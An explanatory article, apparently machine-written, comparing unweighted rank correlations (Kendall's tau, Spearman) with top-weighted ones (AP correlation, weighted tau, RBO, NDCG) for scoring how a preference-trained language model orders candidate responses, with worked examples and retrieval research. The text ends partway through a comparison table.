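# Top-weighted and unweighted rank agreement for judging how a language model orders its responses

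## How a policy ranks responses and how agreement is scored

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it ranks responses from most to least likely. People can rank the same responses from best to worst. Rank agreement measures how closely two such rankings match. Charles Spearman published one common measure in 1904 and Maurice Kendall another in 1938. Both give errors at the top and bottom of a list equal weight. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have long disputed whether they should. People searching the web read the first few results and rarely reach the fiftieth, so perhaps errors near the top should count more.

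The dispute also applies to language models because developers train them on human preferences, hoping to make good responses more likely than bad ones. One way to check whether this worked is to compare the model's ranking of responses with a ranking by quality. The choice of measure determines whether swapping the two best responses counts the same as swapping the two worst.

A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A *candidate set* is the fixed list of responses to one prompt that a test ranks. The *reference ranking* orders that list by quality, according to people, a judge model or a trusted *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score. The *policy ranking* orders the same list by a score derived from the policy.

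Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) built a typical test of this kind in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generated five responses to each with four models of different strength, running one of them at two settings of randomness. A reward model scored the responses, and sorting by score gave the reference ranking. The weakest model wrote the lowest-scoring response in about 80% of the complete sets, while no model wrote the highest-scoring one in more than 39%, even counting both responses from the model that ran at two settings. A policy could therefore get the last place right fairly often by giving low probability to the weak model's style, but finding the best response is harder. Haldar and colleagues then kept only the 2,279 prompts on which neighbouring scores differed by at least 0.5.

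### Preference training in outline

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three phases. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, which yields the *starting policy*. That policy then writes pairs of responses, people pick the better of each pair, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference of their rewards:

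$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a gap of about 1.1 means 75%. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ towards responses with high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

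The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses sampled from the new policy $\pi$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. With no penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well because of errors in the reward model.

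This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix one prompt, treat the probability of each response as a variable, and add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

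Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for all responses, $\log\pi(y)$ must equal $\log\pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the total come to one. Ideal training, in other words, multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

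Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore needs no separate reward model and fits $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ directly to people's choices. This quantity is usually called the *implicit reward*. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes it as a reward for which the current policy would be optimal.

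### Three scores for the same response

So there are at least three ways to read a ranking off a policy. The plainest uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens (the words and word pieces that the model writes one at a time):

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long responses tend to be low in this ranking. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$ to counter this length bias, which gives the length-normalised log-probability. The remaining option is the log-ratio to the starting policy, $\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which is the implicit reward without its constant factor $\beta$.

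These scores can disagree completely. Take three invented responses to one prompt, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Response | Tokens | Log-probability | Per token | Log-probability under starting policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −7 | −0.70 | −6 | −1 |
| Q | 25 | −10 | −0.40 | −10 | 0 |
| R | 15 | −12 | −0.80 | −17 | +5 |

Ranking the responses by log-probability gives the order P, Q, R. Ranking by log-probability per token gives Q, P, R, because Q is long and each of its tokens is fairly likely. Ranking by log-ratio gives R, Q, P, because training raised R's probability the most, though R started so low that it is still the least likely of the three.

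A trained model's implicit reward and its length-normalised score can also order responses differently. Meng and colleagues found that the length-normalised score reversed the order of almost half the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward had ordered correctly. After dividing by length, the score still tended to be higher for longer responses. On held-out responses from the same comparison, the DPO model's length-normalised score had a rank correlation of 0.59 with response length (1 would mean that a longer response always had the higher score).

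Which score matters depends on how the policy is used. In ordinary sampling, the model draws one token after another in proportion to its probability, so the chance of getting a particular response is the product of its token probabilities, which is the exponential of its plain log-probability. In the table, P is about 150 times as likely to come out as R, whatever the log-ratios are. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy by probability because users get samples from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the starting policy. They also report the length-normalised version, but caution that they see no clear way to sample from it. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, describe the per-token average as roughly the quantity that guides generation. That holds for beam search, which keeps several partial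 responses and often ranks them by this average, but not for ordinary sampling, where Chen and colleagues are right to use the plain probability.

Comparing responses by log-probability may mostly reflect which one is shorter. A response of 300 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each has probability $e^{-150}$, so in practice the model will never produce that exact text, and its advantage over a text of probability $e^{-170}$ may come mainly from length. Haldar and colleagues use the length-normalised score in their tests to reduce this effect. Chen and colleagues report that Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, orders 42% of one validation set's pairs correctly by probability and 54% by the length-normalised score, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which score produced the ranking.

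### Counting agreement

Once there are two rankings of the same $n$ responses, the simplest comparison goes pair by pair. There are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 for five responses. If the two rankings put a pair in opposite orders, it is a *misordered pair*. With $C$ correctly ordered pairs and $D$ misordered ones, pairwise accuracy is $C/N$, and Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

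If neither ranking has ties, every pair that is not correct is misordered, so $D = N - C$ and

$$\tau = \frac{C-(N-C)}{N} = 2\cdot\frac{C}{N} - 1 = 2\times\text{pairwise accuracy} - 1$$

The two measures therefore carry the same information on different scales. A policy that orders half the pairs correctly has accuracy 0.5 and tau 0, and one that reverses the whole list has accuracy 0 and tau −1. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) works through the same algebra for machine translation, where an influential paper had presented pairwise accuracy without mentioning its relation to Kendall's measure. For example, one of the models that Haldar and colleagues trained had a pairwise accuracy of 56.58% and a tau of 0.1316, which equals $2 \times 0.5658 - 1$.

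"Ranking accuracy" can also be defined in other ways. When a prompt has more than two candidate responses, Chen and colleagues count it as correct only if the policy reproduces the entire reference ranking. A random order of four responses does this once in 24 tries on average, while random guessing gets half of all pairs right, so the two kinds of accuracy are not comparable.

Spearman's correlation starts from positions instead of pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between a response's place in one ranking and its place in the other, then without ties

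$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation squares each response's displacement, so one long displacement lowers it more than several short ones with the same total. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E. The rankings B A D C E and B C A D E both have two misordered pairs and a tau of 0.6. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for B A D C E, which only swaps neighbours, and 0.7 for B C A D E, in which A drops two places.

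### The running example

The true order is still A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and two policies each make one mistake. Policy 1 swaps the top two responses, and policy 2 swaps the bottom two.

| | Policy ranking | Misordered pair | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman | Best response first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | B A C D E | A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Policy 2 | A B C E D | D and E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

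Whether the two policies should get the same score depends on what someone needs from them. Someone who uses only the top-ranked response gets B from policy 1 and A from policy 2, and won't care about the order of D and E. Someone who worries about how often a policy produces its worst output might care a lot about policy 2's mistake, because it makes E more likely than D.

Policies 1 and 2 get equal scores because neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's correlation changes when both rankings being compared are reversed. Reversing all the lists turns policy 2's mistake into a swap of the first two places, like policy 1's. Spearman's correlation depends on how far a response has moved, but not on where in the list the move happened. Any measure that scores the two policies differently must change under this reversal, either because its weights depend on position or because it uses only part of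 the list (as in the last column).

### Why ideal training can leave ranking errors

It would be natural to treat every misordered pair as a failure of training, but the formula for the optimum shows otherwise. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The order depends on the starting policy as well as on the reward. In this example, $\beta = 1$ and A, B, C, D and E have rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match the true order. If the starting policy gives B a log-probability 1.5 higher than the other four, which are all equal, the optimal policy ranks the responses B A C D E (policy 1). If E has the higher log-probability instead, the optimal policy ranks them A B C E D (policy 2). In both cases the reward model's own ranking is perfect, training has reached its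 exact optimum, and the log-ratio to the starting policy recovers the true order with a tau of 1, but the policy's probabilities give a tau of 0.8.

A smaller $\beta$ helps because it gives the reward more weight. Here the errors disappear once $\beta$ falls below 2/3, the reward gap divided by the head start. Haldar and colleagues prove a general condition of this form for their own training method, whose optimum also multiplies the starting policy by an exponential factor. In their method, the implicit reward always follows the true order, but the policy is guaranteed to follow it only if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the starting policy's worst bias. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, what training aims at depends on the type of penalty as well as the reward, the starting policy and the penalty's strength.

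Chen and colleagues restate the optimum in terms of raters. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the better response, ideal training multiplies its odds against the worse one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With three quarters of raters in favour and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The gap between the probabilities of two whole responses can be much larger. If the better response is 50 tokens longer, and each extra token has probability one half, its length alone makes it about $10^{15}$ times less likely under the starting policy, so it still ranks below the worse response at the optimum.

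## The case for counting every misordered pair equally

Policies 1 and 2 each misorder one pair in ten, so both have a tau of 0.8. One reason to accept this equal score is that it is easy to interpret, since it means a random pair is in the right order 90% of the time. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, also describe tau in terms of swaps. The number of misordered pairs equals the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, which is one for either policy.

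Tau also uses the whole reference ranking. Five ranked responses give ten pairs to compare, and tau counts all of them, while top-1 accuracy depends only on which response the policy puts first. If the reference ranking is A B C D E, a policy that ranks the responses A E D C B has perfect top-1 accuracy even though it reverses the last four. Its tau is −0.2 because six of the ten pairs are in the wrong order.

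Equal weights also leave nothing to tune. Putting more weight at the top of the list favours policy 2, and putting more at the bottom favours policy 1, so a researcher who picks the weights after seeing the results can make either policy win. Yilmaz and colleagues argue for top weighting, but they object to earlier weighted versions of tau because users have to choose arbitrary penalties beforehand. Their own measure, AP correlation, penalises errors near the top more and has no adjustable parameter, but anyone who uses it has to accept how quickly its formula makes the weights fall.

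Tau is also symmetric, so swapping the two rankings doesn't change its value. AP correlation generally does change, as Ferro (2017) points out in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, so the user has to say which ranking is the standard. That's awkward when comparing two judges, neither of whom is the authority. It matters much less when testing a policy, because the reference ranking is the standard by definition. Averaging AP correlation over the two directions also removes the asymmetry.

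### How tau became the standard in retrieval

Retrieval researchers often use tau to compare rankings of search systems rather than rankings of documents. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, gives all participants the same documents and the same search requests, called topics. Human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each topic, and systems are ranked by their average score across topics. But assessors disagree widely about relevance, so a different assessor might have produced a different winner.

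Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested whether the ranking of retrieval systems depends on who judges relevance. She ranked the same systems under different judgments, using three independent sets for 48 topics from the fourth TREC, and correlated the rankings (*Philosophy of IR Evaluation*). *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports very high correlations, even though assessors disagreed substantially about individual documents. NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* attributes the high correlations partly to averaging over many topics. Most topics also have a core of relevant documents on which assessors agree, and systems tend to rank that core above the marginal cases.

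Tau then became the usual test for shortcuts. If a method that took less work ranked systems almost as the full method did, researchers could use it instead. Yilmaz and colleagues list several such uses, including tests of a way to evaluate systems without relevance judgments, a new quality measure called bpref, and predictions of query difficulty. A decade later, *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) still described rank correlation, such as tau, as the common check on low-cost test collections. In language processing, Lapata (2006) also proposed tau, in *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, for judging whether a program had put the pieces of a text in a sensible order.

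Researchers also needed to decide how high tau had to be for two rankings to count as equivalent. Ferro traces the usual thresholds to Voorhees's work on assessors, which treated rankings as equivalent at a tau of 0.9 or more and as noticeably different below 0.8. By 2008, according to Yilmaz and colleagues, most authors who used tau were aiming for 0.9 and called their rankings good if they reached it. That standard isn't especially strict, since a tau of 0.9 allows 61 misordered pairs in a ranking of 50 systems.

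### Trouble with the threshold

Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, showed that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than researchers had assumed. In a passage Ferro quotes, they explain that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range. A very good system and a very bad one are easy to put in order, and each easy pair counts as much as a hard one.

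Ferro checked this on 1,326 search systems, built from every combination of common components, and eight measures of search quality. For each of the 28 pairs of measures, Ferro used tau to compare the two rankings of the systems. In samples of 100 systems and 50 topics, the average tau was above 0.9 for four pairs, but for none once Ferro removed the weakest quarter of the systems. The verdict of "equivalent" therefore depended on how many weak systems were in the sample. But the relative values of tau held up. When Ferro ordered the pairs from most to least similar, removing the weak systems only made two neighbouring pairs swap places.

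Candidate sets of responses have the same weakness. Suppose a policy always recognises E as the worst response and orders the other four at random. On average it gets seven of the ten pairs right, all four with E and half of the other six, for a tau of 0.4. Without E in the set, its average tau would be zero. This could easily happen in the test that Haldar and colleagues built, where one weak model wrote most of the worst responses. Top weighting only reduces the problem, since the same policy's AP correlation averages 0.25. In Ferro's experiment, AP correlation also fell along with tau without the weak systems.

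Melucci (2007), in *On Rank Correlation in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, raised a different problem, which Ferro also discusses. With a long enough list, a significance test will probably find that two rankings agree, and retrieval researchers often have long lists. Melucci's example keeps the top ten items in reverse order while correctly ordered items accumulate below them. The reversal always costs 45 misordered pairs, but the total number of pairs keeps growing:

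| Items in the list | Total pairs | Misordered pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | −1 |
| 20 | 190 | 45 | 0.53 |
| 43 | 903 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 45 | 0.98 |

A method that ranks the ten best systems in exactly reverse order can still pass the 0.9 test if it ranks 33 others correctly. In practice, Ferro did not find that tau rises as lists grow. Average tau was 0.746 with 10 systems, 0.759 with 50 and 0.756 with 100, because real rankings disagree throughout the list and new systems add new errors. Melucci's example is therefore not typical, but it shows how little the top of a long list can affect tau.

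The number of topics had a much larger effect. Average tau rose from 0.67 with 10 topics to 0.81 with 70, and tau for some pairs of measures was above 0.9 on some test collections and below it on others. Kutlu and colleagues add that rank correlations don't account for whether the difference between two systems' scores is statistically significant, so swapping two practically tied systems can lower the correlation as much as swapping a good system and a bad one.

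Most of this counts against fixed thresholds rather than equal weights; only Melucci's example depends on where in the list the errors are. The 0.9 convention would be strange to apply to language models anyway. With five responses and no ties, tau moves in steps of 0.2, so a single misordered pair lowers it to 0.8 and only a perfect ranking passes. Retrieval researchers also average over topics before they rank the systems, which removes much of the noise. A policy test ranks the responses to each prompt separately, so noise in those short rankings lowers tau before any averaging.

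### Whether the weights change the conclusion

If top-weighted and unweighted measures nearly always led to the same conclusions, there would be good reason to use the simpler one by default. Urbano and Marrero (2016) describe both tau and AP correlation as mainstream in retrieval research. Ferro compared the two directly in a large study, drawing 100 random samples at each of 70 combinations of numbers of topics and systems. This gave 196,000 values of each coefficient across the 28 pairs of quality measures.

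AP correlation was lower than tau, on average, for every pair of measures. For average precision and NDCG cut off at rank 20, two widely used measures of search quality, tau averaged 0.78 and AP correlation 0.67. The least similar pair had a tau of 0.59 and an AP correlation of 0.47. Yilmaz and colleagues prove that the two coefficients are equal in expectation when errors are spread evenly over the list, and AP correlation is lower when errors concentrate near the top. The rankings produced by Ferro's quality measures therefore seem to differ more among the best systems than among the rest.

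That shift hardly affected the comparison between pairs. Ranking the 28 pairs by tau and by AP correlation gave two lists that differed by only five swaps, all between neighbours, with a tau of 0.97 between them. Either coefficient would have given almost the same answer about which quality measures resemble each other most. However, these are averages over thousands of samples, and the result for a single comparison could be quite different.

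Ferro also found that tau generally had narrower confidence intervals than AP correlation, especially with few topics. But AP correlation spread the 28 pairs further apart, so the two measures distinguished the pairs about equally well. Differences between pairs made up 51% of the total variation in tau and 52% in AP correlation.

### Equal weights in alignment research

Researchers who train language models on preferences have mostly adopted the unweighted measures. Haldar and colleagues, for example, use Spearman's correlation as their main measure of the whole ranking and also report top-1 accuracy. They put Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy in an appendix because the trends were similar. Spearman's correlation, like tau, ignores where in the list an error occurs.

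Their training objective, by contrast, weights pairs very unequally. It compares each response with the ones below it, using weights that grow with the number of responses below and with the distance between the two being compared. For five responses, the comparison of A with B gets a weight of 0.04 and the comparison of D with E gets 0.10, out of a total of 1. Yet swapping the two best and swapping the two worst count equally in the evaluation. This is consistent, since weights that help a model learn needn't be the ones that matter to its users, but it means the unweighted measure was a separate choice.

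Reporting top-1 accuracy as well is an easy safeguard. In a comparison of six variants of the method on the smallest model, the two measures agreed on which variant was better in 13 of the 15 pairs, and in the other two the gap in top-1 accuracy was within the noise. As in Ferro's study, the choice of measure made little difference to which method looked better.

### The objection from use

Yilmaz and colleagues object to tau because people rarely care equally about all parts of a ranking. They imagine eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8 and two methods of estimating that order. One method gives 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and the other 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Both have five misordered pairs out of 28 and a tau of 0.64, but only the second identifies the best system, which is usually the goal.

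They also found this in real data. In the eighth TREC, one shortcut was to judge only the documents that at least one system had placed in its top six. The resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.898 with the ranking from the full judgments, almost exactly at the conventional threshold. But tau was 0.909 among the ten worst systems and 0.156 among the ten best, so the shortcut was nearly useless for choosing between the leading systems, and the overall tau did not reveal this problem. This is stronger evidence against tau than Melucci's invented list, and it shows that Ferro's averages can hide this kind of failure.

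The person who runs the test often doesn't know how others will use the ranking. Yilmaz and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the end that matters may be "either top or bottom". Someone choosing a search engine wants the best systems, but someone predicting query difficulty wants to find the hardest queries. Similarly, two developers may use the same policy differently: one always takes its highest-ranked candidate, while the other mainly wants to keep terrible answers improbable. A benchmark that both of them read can't weight the list to suit each.

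Equal weights are still based on a guess that every pair is equally likely to matter, and the effect of that guess depends on the length of the list. Of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in a ranking of $n$ items, $n-1$ include the best item, or $2/n$ of the total. In a ranking of 100 systems that is 2%, so tau can be high while the best system is badly misplaced. In a candidate set of five responses it is 40%, and moving A from first place to last would lower tau from 1 to 0.2. The retrieval researchers' objection is therefore weaker for lists as short as those in most policy tests.

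The reply also holds only if the team doesn't know which pairs matter. A team that will only ever show people the policy's top-ranked candidate knows that the order of D and E is irrelevant, so it has no reason to score policies 1 and 2 the same.

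## The case for counting errors among the best responses more

Top-weighted measures score policy 2, which swaps D and E, above policy 1, which swaps A and B. Yilmaz and colleagues argue for such measures by analogy with search. Comparing an estimated ranking of systems with the true one is much like comparing a search engine's results with what the searcher wanted. Researchers had long scored search results with measures that give the first few more weight, and a rank correlation could use the same weights.

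AP correlation, the measure they built this way, gives different scores to the two rankings in their eight-system example, although both have a tau of 0.64. The ranking that scrambles the best four systems gets 0.24, and the one that scrambles the worst four gets 0.77.

### Experiments with search systems

They also tested a shortcut that required even less judging than the top-six one. On the eighth TREC, they judged only the documents that some system had placed first. Across all systems, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.733 and an AP correlation of 0.609 with the full ranking. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, which means the shortcut reversed more pairs of the best systems than it kept in order.

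Yilmaz and colleagues then checked that the position of the errors caused the lower figure. They generated a ranking with the same tau of 0.733 but randomly scattered errors, and its AP correlation was 0.736. They also reversed both real rankings, which moved the shortcut's errors to the bottom. Tau stayed at 0.733 and AP correlation rose to 0.760.

Another experiment re-examined a published claim. Earlier researchers had proposed judging only the documents found by a single manual run, a search in which a person helps the system. They accepted the method because tau was usually at or above 0.9. Yilmaz and colleagues repeated this with one manual run from each of two years, first ranking only the automatic systems and then all of them:

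| Judgments from one manual run | Systems ranked | Kendall's tau | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh TREC | Automatic only | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Seventh TREC | All | 0.954 | 0.864 |
| Eighth TREC | Automatic only | 0.940 | 0.876 |
| Eighth TREC | All | 0.945 | 0.854 |

When the manual systems were included, the method misranked the top systems. It ranked the eleventh-best system first in the seventh TREC and the seventh-best first in the eighth. Tau hardly changed, and even rose slightly in the eighth TREC, but AP correlation fell both times.

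These experiments show that AP correlation is sensitive to errors near the top, but its formula already guarantees that. More usefully, they show that such errors were common in real evaluations and that researchers using tau had accepted methods that made them.

### AP correlation

Average precision scores a list of search results. For each relevant document in the list, it takes the share of documents at or above that position that are relevant, then averages those shares. A mistake near the top lowers many of them. Yilmaz and colleagues describe average precision as the chance that a document is relevant when it is picked at random from those at or above a randomly chosen relevant document.

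AP correlation changes the game slightly. Pick any item except the first, pick another from those above it, and see whether the two are in the right order. If $C(i)$ is the number of items above position $i$ that belong above the item there, the chance of a correct pair is the average of $C(i)/(i-1)$ over positions 2 to $n$. Rescaling it to run from −1 to 1, as for tau, gives

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

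Policy 1 ranks the responses B A C D E. A is in second place, and the only response above it is B, which belongs below it, so the first term is 0. The other three terms are 1 because every response ranked above C, D and E belongs there. The average is 3/4 and AP correlation is 0.50.

For policy 2, whose order is A B C E D, the terms for positions 2, 3 and 4 are all 1. D is in fifth place with A, B, C and E above it. Three of those four belong there, so the term for position 5 is 3/4. The average is 3.75/4 and AP correlation is 0.875.

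The formula gives every position after the first the same total weight and divides it equally among the items above. In a list of five, the pair in the first two places therefore carries a quarter of the weight, while each pair whose lower member is in fifth place carries a sixteenth. Swapping the neighbours at positions $i-1$ and $i$ in a correctly ordered list lowers the score by $2/((n-1)(i-1))$, which for five items is 0.5, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.125 from the top pair to the bottom.

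These penalties also shrink as lists get longer, though more slowly than tau's. In a ranking of 100 items, swapping the first two lowers AP correlation by 0.02 and tau by 0.0004. Melucci's list of 43 items has its top ten in reverse order, which gives a tau of 0.90 but an AP correlation of 0.57. The same reversal in a list of 100 items gives an AP correlation of 0.82, so a top-weighted score can also be high when the top items are in the wrong order.

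### Weighted tau

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) gives a different reason for top weighting: the bottom of a long list may be mostly noise. Vigna ranked about four million English Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. One counts the links to a page, PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages, and harmonic centrality scores a page by how few clicks away it is from others. All three put the article on the United States first and largely agreed on the rest of the top twenty. A fourth measure, closeness, goes wrong on nearly isolated pages, and its top entry was a rural district called Kharqan.

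Kendall's tau showed almost the opposite pattern. Link counts and harmonic centrality had a tau of only 0.62, while harmonic centrality and closeness had the highest value in the comparison, 0.92. Those two agree on most pages but differ sharply on the rest, including those closeness ranks highest. Millions of obscure pages also lowered tau between the sensible measures. Among pages with one or two incoming links, link counts and PageRank had a tau of 0.31, compared with 0.75 overall.

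Vigna's remedy keeps tau's pairs but gives each pair a weight. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the items at positions $i$ and $j$ are in the right order and −1 if they are misordered. Then

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{j}$$

In the running example, responses A to E contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 to the weight of each pair they are in. These contributions add up to 2.283, and each response is in four pairs, so the total weight is 9.133. Policy 1 misorders A and B, a pair that weighs 1.5. The pair then subtracts 1.5 instead of adding it, so policy 1 scores $1 - 3/9.133 = 0.67$. Policy 2 misorders D and E, a pair that weighs only 0.45, so it scores $1 - 0.9/9.133 = 0.90$.

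Vigna adds the two contributions, whereas Grace Shieh's earlier weighted tau multiplied them. Multiplication would give the pair in first and last place a tiny weight in a long list, although swapping those two is about the worst single exchange. AP correlation has a similar problem because its weight depends only on the lower item of a pair. In a list of five, it gives the pair in first and fifth place the same weight as the pair in fourth and fifth. With Vigna's weights, the first pair counts 2.7 times as much as the second.

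The contributions $1/i$ also needed a defence, because they could fall faster or slower. Vigna compared three rates on the Wikipedia rankings, always against the ranking by link count:

| Compared with link counts | Kendall's tau | Logarithmic weights | Hyperbolic weights ($1/i$) | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic centrality | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
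| Closeness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Logarithmic weights give almost the same result as tau because they fall so slowly. Quadratic weights fall so fast that the tail stops mattering and the sensible rankings all look identical. Hyperbolic weights gave the values that best matched Vigna's reading of the top-twenty lists. Vigna admits that this is a judgement by eye, but the weighted measure also revealed a surprisingly high agreement of 0.65 between PageRank and closeness, which Vigna traced to both favouring small groups of pages cut off from the rest.

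The noise argument doesn't transfer easily to language model responses. Obscure web pages are hard to tell apart, but a terrible answer is often easier to recognise than the better of two good ones. In the candidate sets that Haldar and colleagues built, one weak model wrote most of the worst responses, so last place was probably the most reliable part of the reference ranking. The reason for top weighting in such a test therefore has to be how people use the policy.

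### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed RBO for lists that may be incomplete or share only some of their items. It doesn't look at pairs. At each depth $d$ it takes the share of the first $d$ items that the two lists have in common, called the agreement $A_d$, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor $p$:

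$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Agreement for policy 1 is 0 at depth 1, where one list has B and the other has A. From depth 2 onwards it is 1, because both lists then contain A and B. The weights add up to one and the first weight is $1-p$, so policy 1's RBO is $p$, which is 0.90 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.50 at $p = 0.5$.

Policy 2 has full agreement at every depth except 4, where the lists share three of four responses. Its score drops by a quarter of the weight at depth 4, or $(1-p)p^3/4$. That is 0.018 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.016 at $p = 0.5$, so both scores round to 0.98. The two losses are nearly equal because the weight at depth 4 happens to be similar for both values of $p$, 0.073 and 0.0625.

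These figures assume that agreement stays at 1 beyond depth five. The sum has infinitely many terms, so some assumption about the later ones is necessary, and this one is natural because both rankings contain the same five responses.

The parameter $p$ describes a reader who goes down both lists together and, after each depth, continues with probability $p$ or stops. RBO is the expected agreement between the lists at the depth where the reader stops. As Yordanov (2024) notes in *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement*, this reader reads $1/(1-p)$ items on average, which is ten at $p = 0.9$ and two at $p = 0.5$.

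With five candidate responses, $p = 0.9$ puts 66% of the weight on depths of five and beyond, where agreement is always 1 whatever the policy does. Even a policy that exactly reverses the reference ranking scores 0.74, compared with 0.15 at $p = 0.5$. A value of $p$ that suits pages of search results can therefore make a bad policy look good on a short list.

### NDCG and top-1 accuracy

NDCG, which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen developed for search results in the early 2000s, uses quality scores as well as positions. It divides the quality $q_i$ of the response in position $i$ by a logarithm that grows with the position, adds up the results, and compares the sum with that of the perfect order:

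$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose A to E have qualities of 10, 9, 5, 2 and 1. The discounts for the five positions are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, so the perfect order has a discounted sum of 19.43. Policy 1 swaps A and B, which moves one unit of quality from first place to second. This lowers the sum by $1 - 0.631 = 0.369$ and gives an NDCG of 0.981. Policy 2 swaps D and E, which moves one unit from fourth place to fifth. This lowers the sum by only 0.044 and gives an NDCG of 0.998.

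Top-1 accuracy is the simplest and most extreme of these measures. Policy 1 scores 0 and policy 2 scores 1. These are the only possible values on a single prompt, so people report the average over many prompts.

### Why the penalties differ so much

All the top-weighted measures score policy 2 higher, but policy 1's scores range from 0 to 0.981. Part of this range comes from the measures' different scales. Kendall's tau, AP correlation and weighted tau all give a reversed list −1. RBO and NDCG don't, and their lowest possible values depend on $p$, the list length and the quality scores.

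| Measure | Policy 1 (top swap) | Policy 2 (bottom swap) | Reversed list | Top penalty divided by bottom penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1 | 1 |
| Weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.90 | −1 | 3.3 |
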